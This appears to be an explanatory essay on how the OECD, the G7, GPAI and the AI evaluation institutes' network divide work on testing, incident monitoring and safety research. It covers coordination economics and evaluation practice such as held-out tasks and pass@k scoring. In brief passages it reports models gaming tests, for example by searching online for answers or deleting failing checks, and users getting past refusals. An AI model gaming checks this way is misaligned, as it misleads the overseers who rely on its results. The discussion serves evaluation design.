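# Coordinating AI evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research through the OECD and the G7

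## The OECD, the G7 and the bodies that evaluate AI

Several governments now test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, track the harm that AI systems cause, and fund research into making the systems safer. Companies sell the same models in many countries, so governments have some reason to do this work together. Much of the diplomacy takes place through the Group of Seven (G7) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The G7 is a yearly meeting of the leaders of seven large democracies, accompanied by meetings of their ministers. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries with a permanent staff. Separate government bodies, generally called AI safety institutes, test the models and have their own international network.

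### Evaluation, monitoring and safety research

An AI *evaluation*, like a crash test for a car, is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. One common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a recent benchmark that Scale AI developed in partnership with the US government's testing centre. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate or dangerous purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models (the most capable current general-purpose models). By the company's figures, models answered correctly about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a dangerous use. A government worried about chemical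 weapons needs to know both how accurately models answer such questions, which measures their ability, and how readily they answer, which measures their disposition.

An *evaluation standard* for AI specifies how evaluators design, run, score and report a test, so that results from two laboratories are comparable. Without one, results are as hard to compare as crash tests run at different speeds into different barriers. The word "standard" is also used more loosely, which causes some confusion. The OECD describes its AI Principles as the first intergovernmental "standard" on AI, meaning a set of shared policy commitments. These commitments don't specify how to test AI systems. Technical standards from bodies such as ISO and IEC are different from both.

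*Monitoring* covers what happens after an AI system is released, much as accident registers and recall notices do for cars. It needs definitions, reporting channels, a database and people to run them. The OECD already keeps a database of AI incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann put the database's monthly average at 92 in 2022 and 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's transcript of his speech in New Delhi, *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). The database draws on press reports, so some of that rise may reflect journalists' growing interest in AI.

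*Safety research* corresponds to the engineering that produced the airbag. It aims to make products safer or tests better, whereas an evaluation assesses a product that already exists. An example is research into why users can get around a model's refusals through conversation, and how developers might prevent this.

### What the G7 can and cannot do

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission attend for the European Union. The EU never holds the presidency because it is a bloc rather than a single nation (Malay Mail, 2026). Leaders first met in this format in 1975, after the oil crisis, to coordinate economic policy.

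The G7 has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026). The presidency passes to a different country every January, and that country hosts the summit, organises the ministerial and technical meetings and supplies the resources for the year's work. France holds it in 2026, with seven ministerial tracks (one of them for digital affairs) and almost 60 working groups, and the United States follows in 2027. This arrangement suits leaders who want a frank conversation, but it is poorly suited to a database or a testing method, which somebody has to maintain after the presidency changes. The G7 also cannot make law. Leaders sign political commitments that each government must then carry out at home, which it may fail to do.

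G7 members adopt texts by consensus, so any one of them can keep a sentence out. At the Évian summit in June 2026, France preferred to keep the United States in the conversation. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) argues that France could have published additional "non-G7" declarations with the other five members and partner countries, without asking the United States to sign. Analysts at the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group found that the discussions centred on a narrower range of issues than usual, close to President Trump's priorities. The summit still produced nine consensus documents, according to a count by IDDRI, a French policy institute. The consensus rule seems to limit what members agree on to what the least willing member will accept, more than it prevents agreement.

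For AI, it matters a good deal which member that is, because most of the leading frontier developers are American companies. The other six members could easily write a declaration, but it would not include the one government with direct authority over those developers.

The G7's more lasting achievements have usually ended up with other organisations. The French Foreign Ministry credits the group with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and with advancing the 2021 international tax agreement, which governments concluded at the OECD.

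### What the OECD adds

The OECD has the continuity that the G7 lacks, with a permanent Secretariat and standing committees of government delegates, including a Working Party on AI Governance that dates from March 2022. Outside experts advise the delegates. The OECD also runs a public observatory with a database of AI policies from almost 70 countries, which lets a ministry see what others have tried. In his speech, Cormann listed much the same functions, including tracking investment and computing capacity, classifying risks, comparing national policies and convening governments, but he did not list testing frontier models.

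It can also produce legal instruments, more than 500 of them since 1961. In its guide to these, the OECD distinguishes several types, and the difference between two of them recurs throughout the subject:

- A **Decision** is legally binding on every member except those that abstain when the OECD Council adopts it. It sets out specific rights and obligations and may include a monitoring mechanism.
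- A **Recommendation** is not legally binding. It expresses a political commitment, with an expectation that the governments adhering to it will do their best to carry it out.

A government that dislikes a proposed OECD Decision can abstain and let the other members bind themselves to it, whereas a G7 text needs the agreement of all seven members. Within the OECD, members can also negotiate international agreements that bind only the parties.

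The Council chose the weaker form, a recommendation, for AI. The *OECD's Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), known as the OECD AI Principles, contains five principles and five recommendations to governments. The principles concern inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The Council adopted them in May 2019. A month later, leaders of the G20, a larger group that includes China and India, endorsed principles drawn from them. The OECD updated the text in 2024. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, the Principles also fed into the G7's later work on advanced AI. They give governments a common vocabulary and shared aims, but they do not specify how safe a model has to be or how to determine whether it is safe enough.

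### GPAI and the countries outside the OECD

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in June 2020 as a separate initiative of fourteen countries and the European Union. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work and kept its name. The merger matters mainly because it brings in countries outside the OECD, such as India, Brazil and Singapore, which take part in GPAI on an equal footing with OECD members.

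The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists the European Union and 46 countries as members of the Global Partnership on AI, including Malta and Saudi Arabia, which joined in February 2026. El Balad's *مصر تنضم رسميا إلى الشراكة العالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Egypt has since accepted an invitation to join, which makes 47 countries if no others have joined or left. An applicant must adhere to the AI Principles, show an active role in responsible AI, be able to nominate qualified experts, and pay EUR 20 000 a year. Existing members admit applicants by consensus, so any of them can veto an applicant.

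A Council of ministers and senior stakeholders sets GPAI's direction. A Plenary meets twice a year to approve the programme of work and endorse policy documents. Companies, trade unions and civil society groups attend the Plenary as observers but do not take part in its decisions. More than 500 experts contribute through working groups, with centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo, and the OECD Secretariat provides support. GPAI therefore offers broad participation and advice, but its wider membership does not make the Principles legally binding.

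China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI. Along with Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, it is one of the 29 founding states of a rival forum of sorts, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan becomes founding member of World AI Cooperation Organization*.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 and the OECD have divided AI work between them most clearly in the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023. The process produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. A year later, under Italy's presidency, G7 members asked the OECD to devise a way of monitoring who applies the code, according to the OECD's page *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD responded with a public questionnaire for companies, also called the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework.

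### The institutes and their Network

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Many no longer use that name. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Canadian and Singaporean institutes still have "safety" in their names.

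NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes an American centre that makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. The centre also evaluates foreign models, recently including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Other governments therefore share methods with a partner whose job includes resisting some of the rules they might want to base on the results.

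In November 2024 the institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The overlap with the other bodies is large but incomplete. Germany and Italy belong to the G7 but are represented in the Network only through the EU, and Kenya belongs to the Network but not to GPAI.

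After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects evolving priorities and is meant to help the science of measurement keep pace with the technology. The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name. Trade journalists noticed the omission at once, as the title of MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) shows. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets the change more favourably, as a shift from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks to rigorous and comparable methods for assessing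 capabilities and risks.

Both readings have some merit. The network's stated subject is now wider, since a network for measurement can study any capability, harmful or not. But its stated activity is measurement, and the announcement contains no joint commitment to reduce risks, report incidents or fund research into safer models. The participants have not settled how far measurement should focus on harm. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists as an open question whether evaluators should work from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the trait being tested could lead to real-world harm.

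Governments with different motives can share the new purpose. AISI presents common methods as a way to build trust and encourage adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Members who disagree about regulation can still agree that an evaluator should report how many attempts a model had. The Network has kept working since the change, and by July 2026 it had completed its first guidance on best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

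### Who does what now

| Body | Who takes part | What it can issue | Its part in the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 countries, with the EU attending | Political statements, by consensus | Sets priorities and asks other bodies to act on them |
| OECD | 38 countries | Non-binding Recommendations, binding Decisions | Monitoring: incident data, company reports, policy comparison |
| GPAI | 47 countries and the EU | Policy documents and a programme of work | Brings in non-OECD governments and outside experts |
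| The Network | 9 countries and the EU | Guidance on best practice | Common methods of evaluation |
| National institutes | One government each (or the EU) | Test results and technical guidance | Evaluation, and part of the safety research |

Evaluation belongs fairly clearly with the institutes, where the people who test models work, and monitoring with the OECD, where the people who keep the incident records work. Safety research is more scattered. None of the four international bodies can currently order a company to submit a model for testing or to report an accident. Where that power exists, it comes from national or EU law.

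Some researchers think this is too little. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). They argued that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Her claim covers only the countries where the Act applies. The scientists' proposal would require governments to give a new body powers they have so far withheld from existing ones.

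## Deciding which safety work is worth coordinating

Whether governments need a new international body, an existing one or none depends on the task. Some safety work is far more valuable when many countries do it the same way, while other work gains little from coordination and is slowed by it. A task is worth coordinating only if countries would achieve more together, after accounting for the time lost to meetings and delays and the harm from leaks, than they would by working alone and copying whatever the others publish.

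How easily others can copy safety work affects whether it is worth coordinating, because some of this work is close to a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as something available to all that people can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate is one example, and a published method for making models refuse dangerous requests comes close. Because everyone benefits no matter who pays, each government has a reason to let another pay, which economists call free-riding. Computing power and skilled staff are not public goods, since whoever has them can withhold them, and an engineer busy with one test can't run another. A lower risk of AI disasters may therefore be a public good even though many of the resources that produce it are not.

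### How countries' contributions combine

How much free-riding to expect depends on how separate efforts combine to produce a result. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out three possible rules in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies much the same division to international problems, and the examples below come from that book. The three efforts are invented.

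| Rule | What counts | Result if three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | The total | 16 | Limiting climate change |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | 2 | Eradicating polio |
| Best shot | The largest contribution | 9 | Deflecting an asteroid |

Under summation, a country can cut its effort and hope that others fill the gap. Under the weakest-link rule, no other country can fill the gap, so a country that cuts its effort also hurts itself. Under best shot, only the largest effort matters, so every capable country is tempted to wait for another. Hirshleifer showed that underprovision is a milder problem under weakest link than under summation, and a worse one under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in turn under each rule and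 found the pattern the theory predicts.

For weakest-link goods, Todd Sandler's *Global Public Goods* (2023), a presentation to the UN, recommends strengthening the countries that lag. One rich country or a small group can often provide best-shot goods, although several capable countries may have to agree on who does what.

Summation is harder because free-riders have to be dealt with. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, recounts Barrett's comparison of two environmental treaties. Once enough countries had signed, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals threatened trade sanctions against those that stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases applied to only 38 wealthy countries, and more than 150 others could free-ride. Anomaly adds that the ozone chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, so treaty design explains only part of the difference.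 G7 declarations and OECD Recommendations carry no sanctions, so they are much better suited to joint work that requires little from each country than to work that requires a lot.

International timekeeping is in another category, which Barrett covers in a separate chapter on coordination and global standards. Countries gain from using the same system of time zones, and one that invents its own mainly inconveniences itself. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Each party benefits more from a standard as more parties use it, so once they have settled on one, no party gains by abandoning it alone. According to lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), which summarise Barrett's later work, states struggle to enforce agreements to cooperate but find it relatively easy to coordinate.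 This is encouraging for the OECD, whose usual instruments depend on willing governments.

### Fitting AI safety work to the rules

Evaluation involves several tasks that call for different kinds of cooperation. Inventing a good test is roughly a best-shot task, since one competent team can produce a method that everyone else copies. Getting evaluators to report results in the same way is a coordination game. A government might reasonably leave test design to whoever is best at it and negotiate only reporting standards. Testing in many languages looks more like summation, because each country contributes speakers and cultural knowledge that the others lack.

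The best-shot comparison is imperfect even for invention. Everyone can see whether a rocket has diverted an asteroid, but it is much harder to see whether a test has found everything a model can do. Without a common way to compare methods, governments may not know which one is best.

Sandler classes the surveillance of disease outbreaks as a weakest-link good, and Blomquist and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for AI, suggesting basic incident monitoring wherever companies develop or deploy it. I think that fits only some incidents. Companies sell the same model in many countries, so a fault that nobody records in Italy may well turn up in Canada. But if an accident happens inside a developer's own laboratory, perhaps only the host country could hear of it. Overall, incident data seem closer to what Sandler calls a weighted sum, in which every contribution helps but some count for more.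 Reports from countries that host the main developers would carry the most weight.

An early-warning system may also need a minimum level of participation to be useful, and nobody knows what that minimum is for AI. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports experiments on how people contribute when they don't know the threshold. Uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule and had no effect on contributions under summation. Non-binding pledges improved the chance of success under both rules. The G7 mostly produces pledges, so this finding is mildly encouraging, though results from experimental subjects may not apply to finance ministries.

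Safety research fits the best-shot rule when one discovery could help everybody. Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on such problems and give the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. But nobody knows in advance which line of research will succeed, so funding only one team could mean choosing the wrong one. Governments may gain more by telling one another what they are funding, so that they try different approaches, than by merging their budgets, although joint funds can also support several approaches.

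The framework works best for outcomes that nearly everyone wants. Anomaly criticises Barrett for extending it to matters such as genetic enhancement, where people disagree about what is good. "AI safety" can also include goals that are disputed. Governments of every kind would like to keep models from helping terrorists make nerve gas, but they will not readily agree on which answers about politics are biased. They would have to agree on this before they could create a joint test of political bias.

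### A worked example of sharing the cost

The simplest reason to share an evaluation is to save money. In an invented example, eight jurisdictions each spend 10 million on their own test suite (a collection of tests with the software to run them), or 80 million in all. A single shared suite also costs 10 million to build, but each jurisdiction spends a further 3 million on meetings, staff and agreeing on changes. The total is 10 + (8 × 3) = 34 million, a saving of 46 million.

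If each member must also spend 6 million adapting the suite to its own languages, laws and computer systems, the total rises by 48 million to 82 million, which eliminates the saving.

In general, let *C* be the cost of one suite, *n* the number of members, *k* the coordination cost per member and *a* the adaptation cost per member. Working separately costs *nC*, and sharing costs *C* + *n*(*k* + *a*). Sharing is cheaper when

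*k* + *a* < *C*(1 − 1/*n*).

With eight members and a suite that costs 10 million, the right-hand side is 8.75 million. Coordination costs 3 million per member, so adaptation must cost each member less than 5.75 million. With only two members, that limit falls to 2 million. Larger groups can therefore tolerate more adaptation, provided that the coordination cost per member doesn't rise as they grow. It often does rise, because larger groups have more disagreements to settle.

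Adaptation costs are likely to vary a good deal. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) advises developing countries to avoid a one-size-fits-all approach and to choose what to check based on their own national risk assessments. A country that follows this advice may need to make substantial changes to a suite designed around rich countries' concerns.

The 80 million figure also assumes that all eight governments would otherwise build a suite. If only three would, building separately would cost 30 million, slightly less than the 34 million for the shared suite. But sharing would also give a suite to the other five governments, which may be the better reason to do it.

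Government budgets also don't capture every benefit. Eight jurisdictions might pay the extra 2 million in the 82 million case to get results they can compare. Developers could also save money if one test replaced eight, much as chemical companies do when OECD countries accept one another's safety tests. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* claims more broadly that compatible approaches to managing AI risk would reduce both enforcement and compliance costs. Those savings depend on governments dropping their own requirements, because developers would face nine tests if all eight jurisdictions kept their national tests and added the international one.

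### What coordination can cost

Delay is the most familiar drawback of international cooperation. ITER, the international experimental fusion reactor project, is nine years behind schedule despite its members' pooled resources, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Fusion is also technically difficult, so cooperation can't be blamed for the whole delay. But unlike a reactor, an AI test may no longer be useful if it arrives late, because the models it was meant for will have been replaced.

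Governments can also agree on evaluation methods too early. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's website, Lee Tiedrich (2026) sees an emerging consensus, even among jurisdictions that regulate AI differently, that current evaluations fall short. Tests often fail to predict how a model performs in real use, and some produce inflated scores. This consensus is a reason for governments to work together on better methods and to avoid making today's permanent.

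A second invented example shows why a bad choice is hard to undo in a coordination game. Eight institutes use method A, and each gets one point for every other institute whose results it can compare with its own, so each has 7 points. Method B is better and gives its users 2 extra points. If all eight switched, each would have 9, but an institute that switches alone falls to 2, so nobody wants to go first. Once three have switched, a fourth does better by joining them (5 points) than by staying (4), and the rest follow. Until the rest follow, the first three are worse off than when they started. A fixed date for reviewing the method helps because everyone can then switch together.

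Aviation, nuclear and food safety rules mostly began at the national or regional level and later fed into international ones. Blomquist and colleagues see this as a possible path for AI. It gives governments time to find out which methods work, but each may become attached to its own. In a speech at the AI Standards Hub Global Summit, the OECD's Jerry Sheehan warned that standardisation without the proper groundwork could reinforce regulatory fragmentation.

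A shared method can also give everybody the same blind spot. Suppose any one test suite has a 20% chance of missing a particular dangerous ability (again, an invented figure). If eight governments rely on one suite, there is a 20% chance that they all miss it. If they use two suites with unrelated faults, the chance that both miss it is 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The real chance is probably higher, since evaluators read the same papers and often use the same software, which gives their suites related faults. Even so, some of the savings from sharing are worth spending on a second, independent team. In the earlier example, two complete shared suites would cost 68 million before local adaptation, which is still less than eight separate ones.

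Setting standards can also be political. To prevent favouritism, World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues argue that Chinese actors have promoted standards internationally and then used these rules as cover to impose them on foreign companies in China. They regard such misuse as the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

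### What rivals can safely share

Countries that distrust each other have sometimes cooperated on safety because each stood to gain. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues use this and other cases to ask what the equivalent might be for AI.

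They consider whether joint work could advance AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage. After applying these four concerns to four areas of technical work, they judge two areas to be easier for rivals to share and two harder.

| Area | Judgement | Main danger | Safer part to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems or data centres) | Easier | Inspectors learn about hardware and its weaknesses | Checks limited to agreed facts, developed in the open |
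| Protocols (written procedures and good practice) | Easier | Governments bend them to national interests | Incident definitions and reporting practices |
| Infrastructure (computing power and research software) | Harder | Misuse of computing power, or hidden backdoors | General software for running tests |
| Evaluations | Harder | Test methods reveal dangerous abilities or how to improve them | Tests for false or biased content, and research on reliability |

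Evaluation is sensitive partly because of *elicitation*, the techniques that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A tester who shares such a technique also shares a way to make models more capable. A good test of a dangerous ability can also serve as a target for anyone trying to build a model that has it. Writing the test may also require secret knowledge. For example, an evaluator can't estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a power grid without knowing where the grid is vulnerable.

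Blomquist and colleagues describe a related "safety-capability paradox". Research into how models work internally can make them easier to supervise but also more powerful. They think governments can separate some work from this problem fairly cleanly, including incident response procedures, documentation standards and tools that detect harmful content.

Rival countries already share some AI safety work. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most such papers have no foreign co-author. In 2024, thirty countries, including China and the United States, contributed to an interim scientific report on AI safety. The report summarised published research, which is one of the safest forms of cooperation.

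The four-area ranking is expert judgement, since nobody has measured how often such cooperation leaks. It also covers only the risks, and the benefits of cooperating could be too small to justify the effort in a safe area or large enough to justify the risk in a dangerous one. Allies can accept more risk than rivals can, and the British and American institutes have tested models together. But anyone, including China, can use a method that the OECD publishes, so governments should apply the test for rivals to anything published, even if only allies helped write it.

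### If a few Americans hold most of the access and skill

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that most countries have much to contribute. They could argue that other governments should leave the testing to the American centre, which already has agreements with developers, and read the results. There is some support for this view in economics. Best-shot goods come from whoever is most capable, and Sandler notes that inequality between countries promotes their supply. A country with enough at stake may provide such a good even without help.

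Having too many participants can also make it unclear who is responsible. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety a global public good could make the companies and states with the most power over it less accountable. They add that governments waste time negotiating agreements on work that a single organisation can do effectively.

The sceptic is probably right that many governments would add little to tests of dangerous abilities in unreleased models. Expert staff are scarce, and sharing secret material with more agencies makes leaks more likely, so it would make little sense to ask every member of the Network to build its own laboratory for chemical weapons tests.

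But skill in testing models is spread across more countries than access to them. In a pilot joint test, the Network used *Inspect*, software from the British institute, and *Moonshot*, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. People in other countries will also often be the first to notice when American companies' models fail in languages and settings that American testers know poorly. Neither contribution requires access to an unreleased model.

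Relying on one supplier is also risky because the American centre's mandate to resist some foreign regulation may leave it no reason to study the questions that other governments want answered. If the centre's budget or priorities change, a country that has kept no expertise can neither replace the work nor judge the results it receives. Hirshleifer's finding that free-riding is worst for best-shot goods applies here too, since the other countries have saved money by doing nothing.

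A sensible division of labour would leave the most sensitive testing to a few well-equipped institutes and involve many more countries in definitions, reporting, language coverage and checking published methods. Even then, a country with no frontier developer of its own would still depend on a company's consent, its own laws or a partner's goodwill for access to a model before release.

### A checklist for sorting tasks

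A government can ask these questions about a proposed task, in order, and stop at the first answer that settles the matter:

1. Would sharing the details help an attacker or a rival more than it helps the defenders? If so, leave the work national, or confine it to a few trusted partners.
2. Can one country do the job well enough for everyone, and is it likely to continue? If so, leave it national and ask that country to publish what it safely can.
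3. Do specialists still disagree about the right method? If so, share results informally and set a date to look again.
4. Would the work lose much of its value if each country did it differently, or cost much less if they did it together? If neither, informal sharing is enough.
5. Are the savings, or the value of comparable results, greater than the cost of coordination and local adaptation? If so, coordinate. If not, share informally.

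| Treatment | Tasks that probably belong there |
|---|---|
| Coordinate | Definitions of incidents; basic reporting forms; what an evaluator must disclose about a test; versions of a test in several languages |
| Share informally | Experimental test methods; failed experiments; plans for research funding |
| Leave national | Tests that draw on classified weapons knowledge; details of weaknesses in national infrastructure; the most powerful elicitation techniques |

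## Writing a common method for evaluating AI models

Rules for describing a test are among the things most worth agreeing on, and the Network has begun to write them. Its first guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, dates from July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not build) and covers automated evaluations of language models, in which software scores the answers. Much of it builds on a draft by the American centre (then still called CAISI), and both texts are voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the draft for comment in January 2026.

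The Network's guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something. It also leaves out AI agents, which use tools and take many steps by themselves. A government worried about cyberattacks or weapons would want most of these covered. The Network says many of its practices also suit agents, and AISI says the Network's members plan to give agents particular attention next.

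### The claim and the tasks

An evaluator starts by deciding what the result is for. The Network then asks for a precise definition of the ability to be measured, which it calls the *measurement construct*. For example, "finds a planted security flaw in a program of up to 1,000 lines, without human help" is specific enough for a laboratory to test, while "good at hacking" is too vague. If finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, the evaluator should measure them separately. The evaluator should also explain why the chosen tasks are good evidence of the ability (construct validity).

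The eight points members agreed on in San Diego in December 2025 begin with the same demand for a clear objective. The members left open whether every test needs a risk model. A test of how well models find flaws does not need one if the aim is to compare products, but a minister who reads the result as a measure of danger is relying on a risk model, even if nobody has written one down.

The Network assumes that evaluators will choose an existing benchmark and gives no advice on building one. Evaluators should read some of the questions and check that they are varied, numerous and of suitable difficulty. They should also consider whether models may have seen the questions in training. A human baseline helps, because a score of 10% could be poor or impressive depending on how well people do. Many evaluations lack one, as NIST notes in a list of open questions about measurement.

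The San Diego points also include testing across languages and cultures because, as AISI reports, safeguards may work differently from place to place. The July guidance gives no instructions for this testing, which is a surprising omission for an international body and probably one of the easier ones to fix.

### How hard to try

Two laboratories can give the same model the same tasks and get different scores because one worked harder to elicit the model's best performance. Using the same prompts would remove the difference, but a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. The Network therefore says that evaluators should always score answers in the same way but can vary how they obtain them, depending on the purpose of the test. A hospital choosing between two products would probably hold the prompts constant. An institute that wants to know the most a model can do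 should adjust them for each model.

Adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score inflates it, much as practising on the actual exam paper would. The Network counts this among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, to see how the model behaves
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for trying out prompts and settings
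- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator does not look at until the tuning is over

On a benchmark of 200 tasks, this leaves only 40 to 60 for the score, which makes it much less precise. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and accepts a smaller tuning share when there are many tasks.

Evaluators should also record what they tried and the final settings, including how much reasoning the model could do, whether its safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran it, since some providers run a compressed version of a model that performs worse. Setting the model's randomness (its "temperature") to zero does not make its answers identical from run to run.

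None of this specifies how much effort is enough. One laboratory could spend an afternoon on elicitation and another three months, and both could follow the guidance. What to prioritise on a limited budget was also left open in San Diego. According to AISI, the French institute has since suggested starting from the decision that the result will inform, running light tests, and testing further if they find something. That is sensible for a small team, but a light test that finds nothing may have been too light to detect a problem. The same difficulty arises under the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks. The European Commission's *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) concedes that deciding how much testing this requires is not straightforward.

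### Counting attempts and scoring answers

The number of attempts allowed at each task can change a headline score more than differences between models do. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 67%. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in five attempts *pass@5*.

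| What counts as solving a task | Score |
|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 20% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 67% |
| At least three successes in five attempts | 6% |

All three scores describe the same model. An attacker who can immediately tell whether an attack has worked needs only one success, so 67% is the relevant score for security. For a company that wants to leave the model unsupervised, the relevant score is 6%.

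The result also depends on the attempts being independent. A model that always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the others scores 20% whether it gets one attempt or five. Readers need the results for each task to distinguish this model from one whose attempts are independent.

The Network recommends making several attempts per task and stating clearly how the evaluator combined them, but it does not set the number of attempts or the rule for combining them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the CAISI draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers tested 14 frontier models, with five runs per task, and found that reliability had improved only slightly across models released between early 2024 and late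 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. Their results are preliminary and come from a few benchmarks. Still, a standard could address most of their concern at little expense by requiring evaluators to publish both the single-attempt score and the score over a fixed number of attempts.

Scoring is simple when a program can check the answer. For longer answers, evaluators often use a second language model as a judge and give it written criteria. The Network wants evaluators to compare the judge's scores with human scores on a representative sample. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) warns that such judges can be inconsistent and may share the biases of the system under test.

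Answer keys contain mistakes too. When the Princeton University researchers removed known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly all the agents were better at predicting their own failures than they had seemed. Models can also get marks without solving the task, for example by searching for the answers online or deleting the check that their program fails. The Network's remedy is to cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it and to read the transcripts.

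### When two laboratories disagree

Suppose two laboratories each test a model on 200 tasks in independent runs. One gets 60% and the other 66%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference. Here it is 6 ± 9.4 points, or roughly −3 to +15. The interval includes zero, so the laboratories may not disagree at all. If each had held back only 50 tasks for the final score, the interval would be about −13 to +25. They would need roughly 500 tasks each for the interval around a 6-point difference to exclude zero.

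This calculation treats the laboratories' tasks as two separate samples. If both laboratories used the same 200 tasks, they could compare results task by task, and the answer might change. Suppose both record success on 114 tasks, the first alone on 6 and the second alone on 18. The totals are again 120 and 132, or 60% and 66%, but the interval for the difference is now about 1 to 11 percentage points, which is fairly good evidence that the laboratories ran the test differently. Nobody could detect this from the two percentages alone, which is another reason to publish results for each task, or at least exchange them privately.

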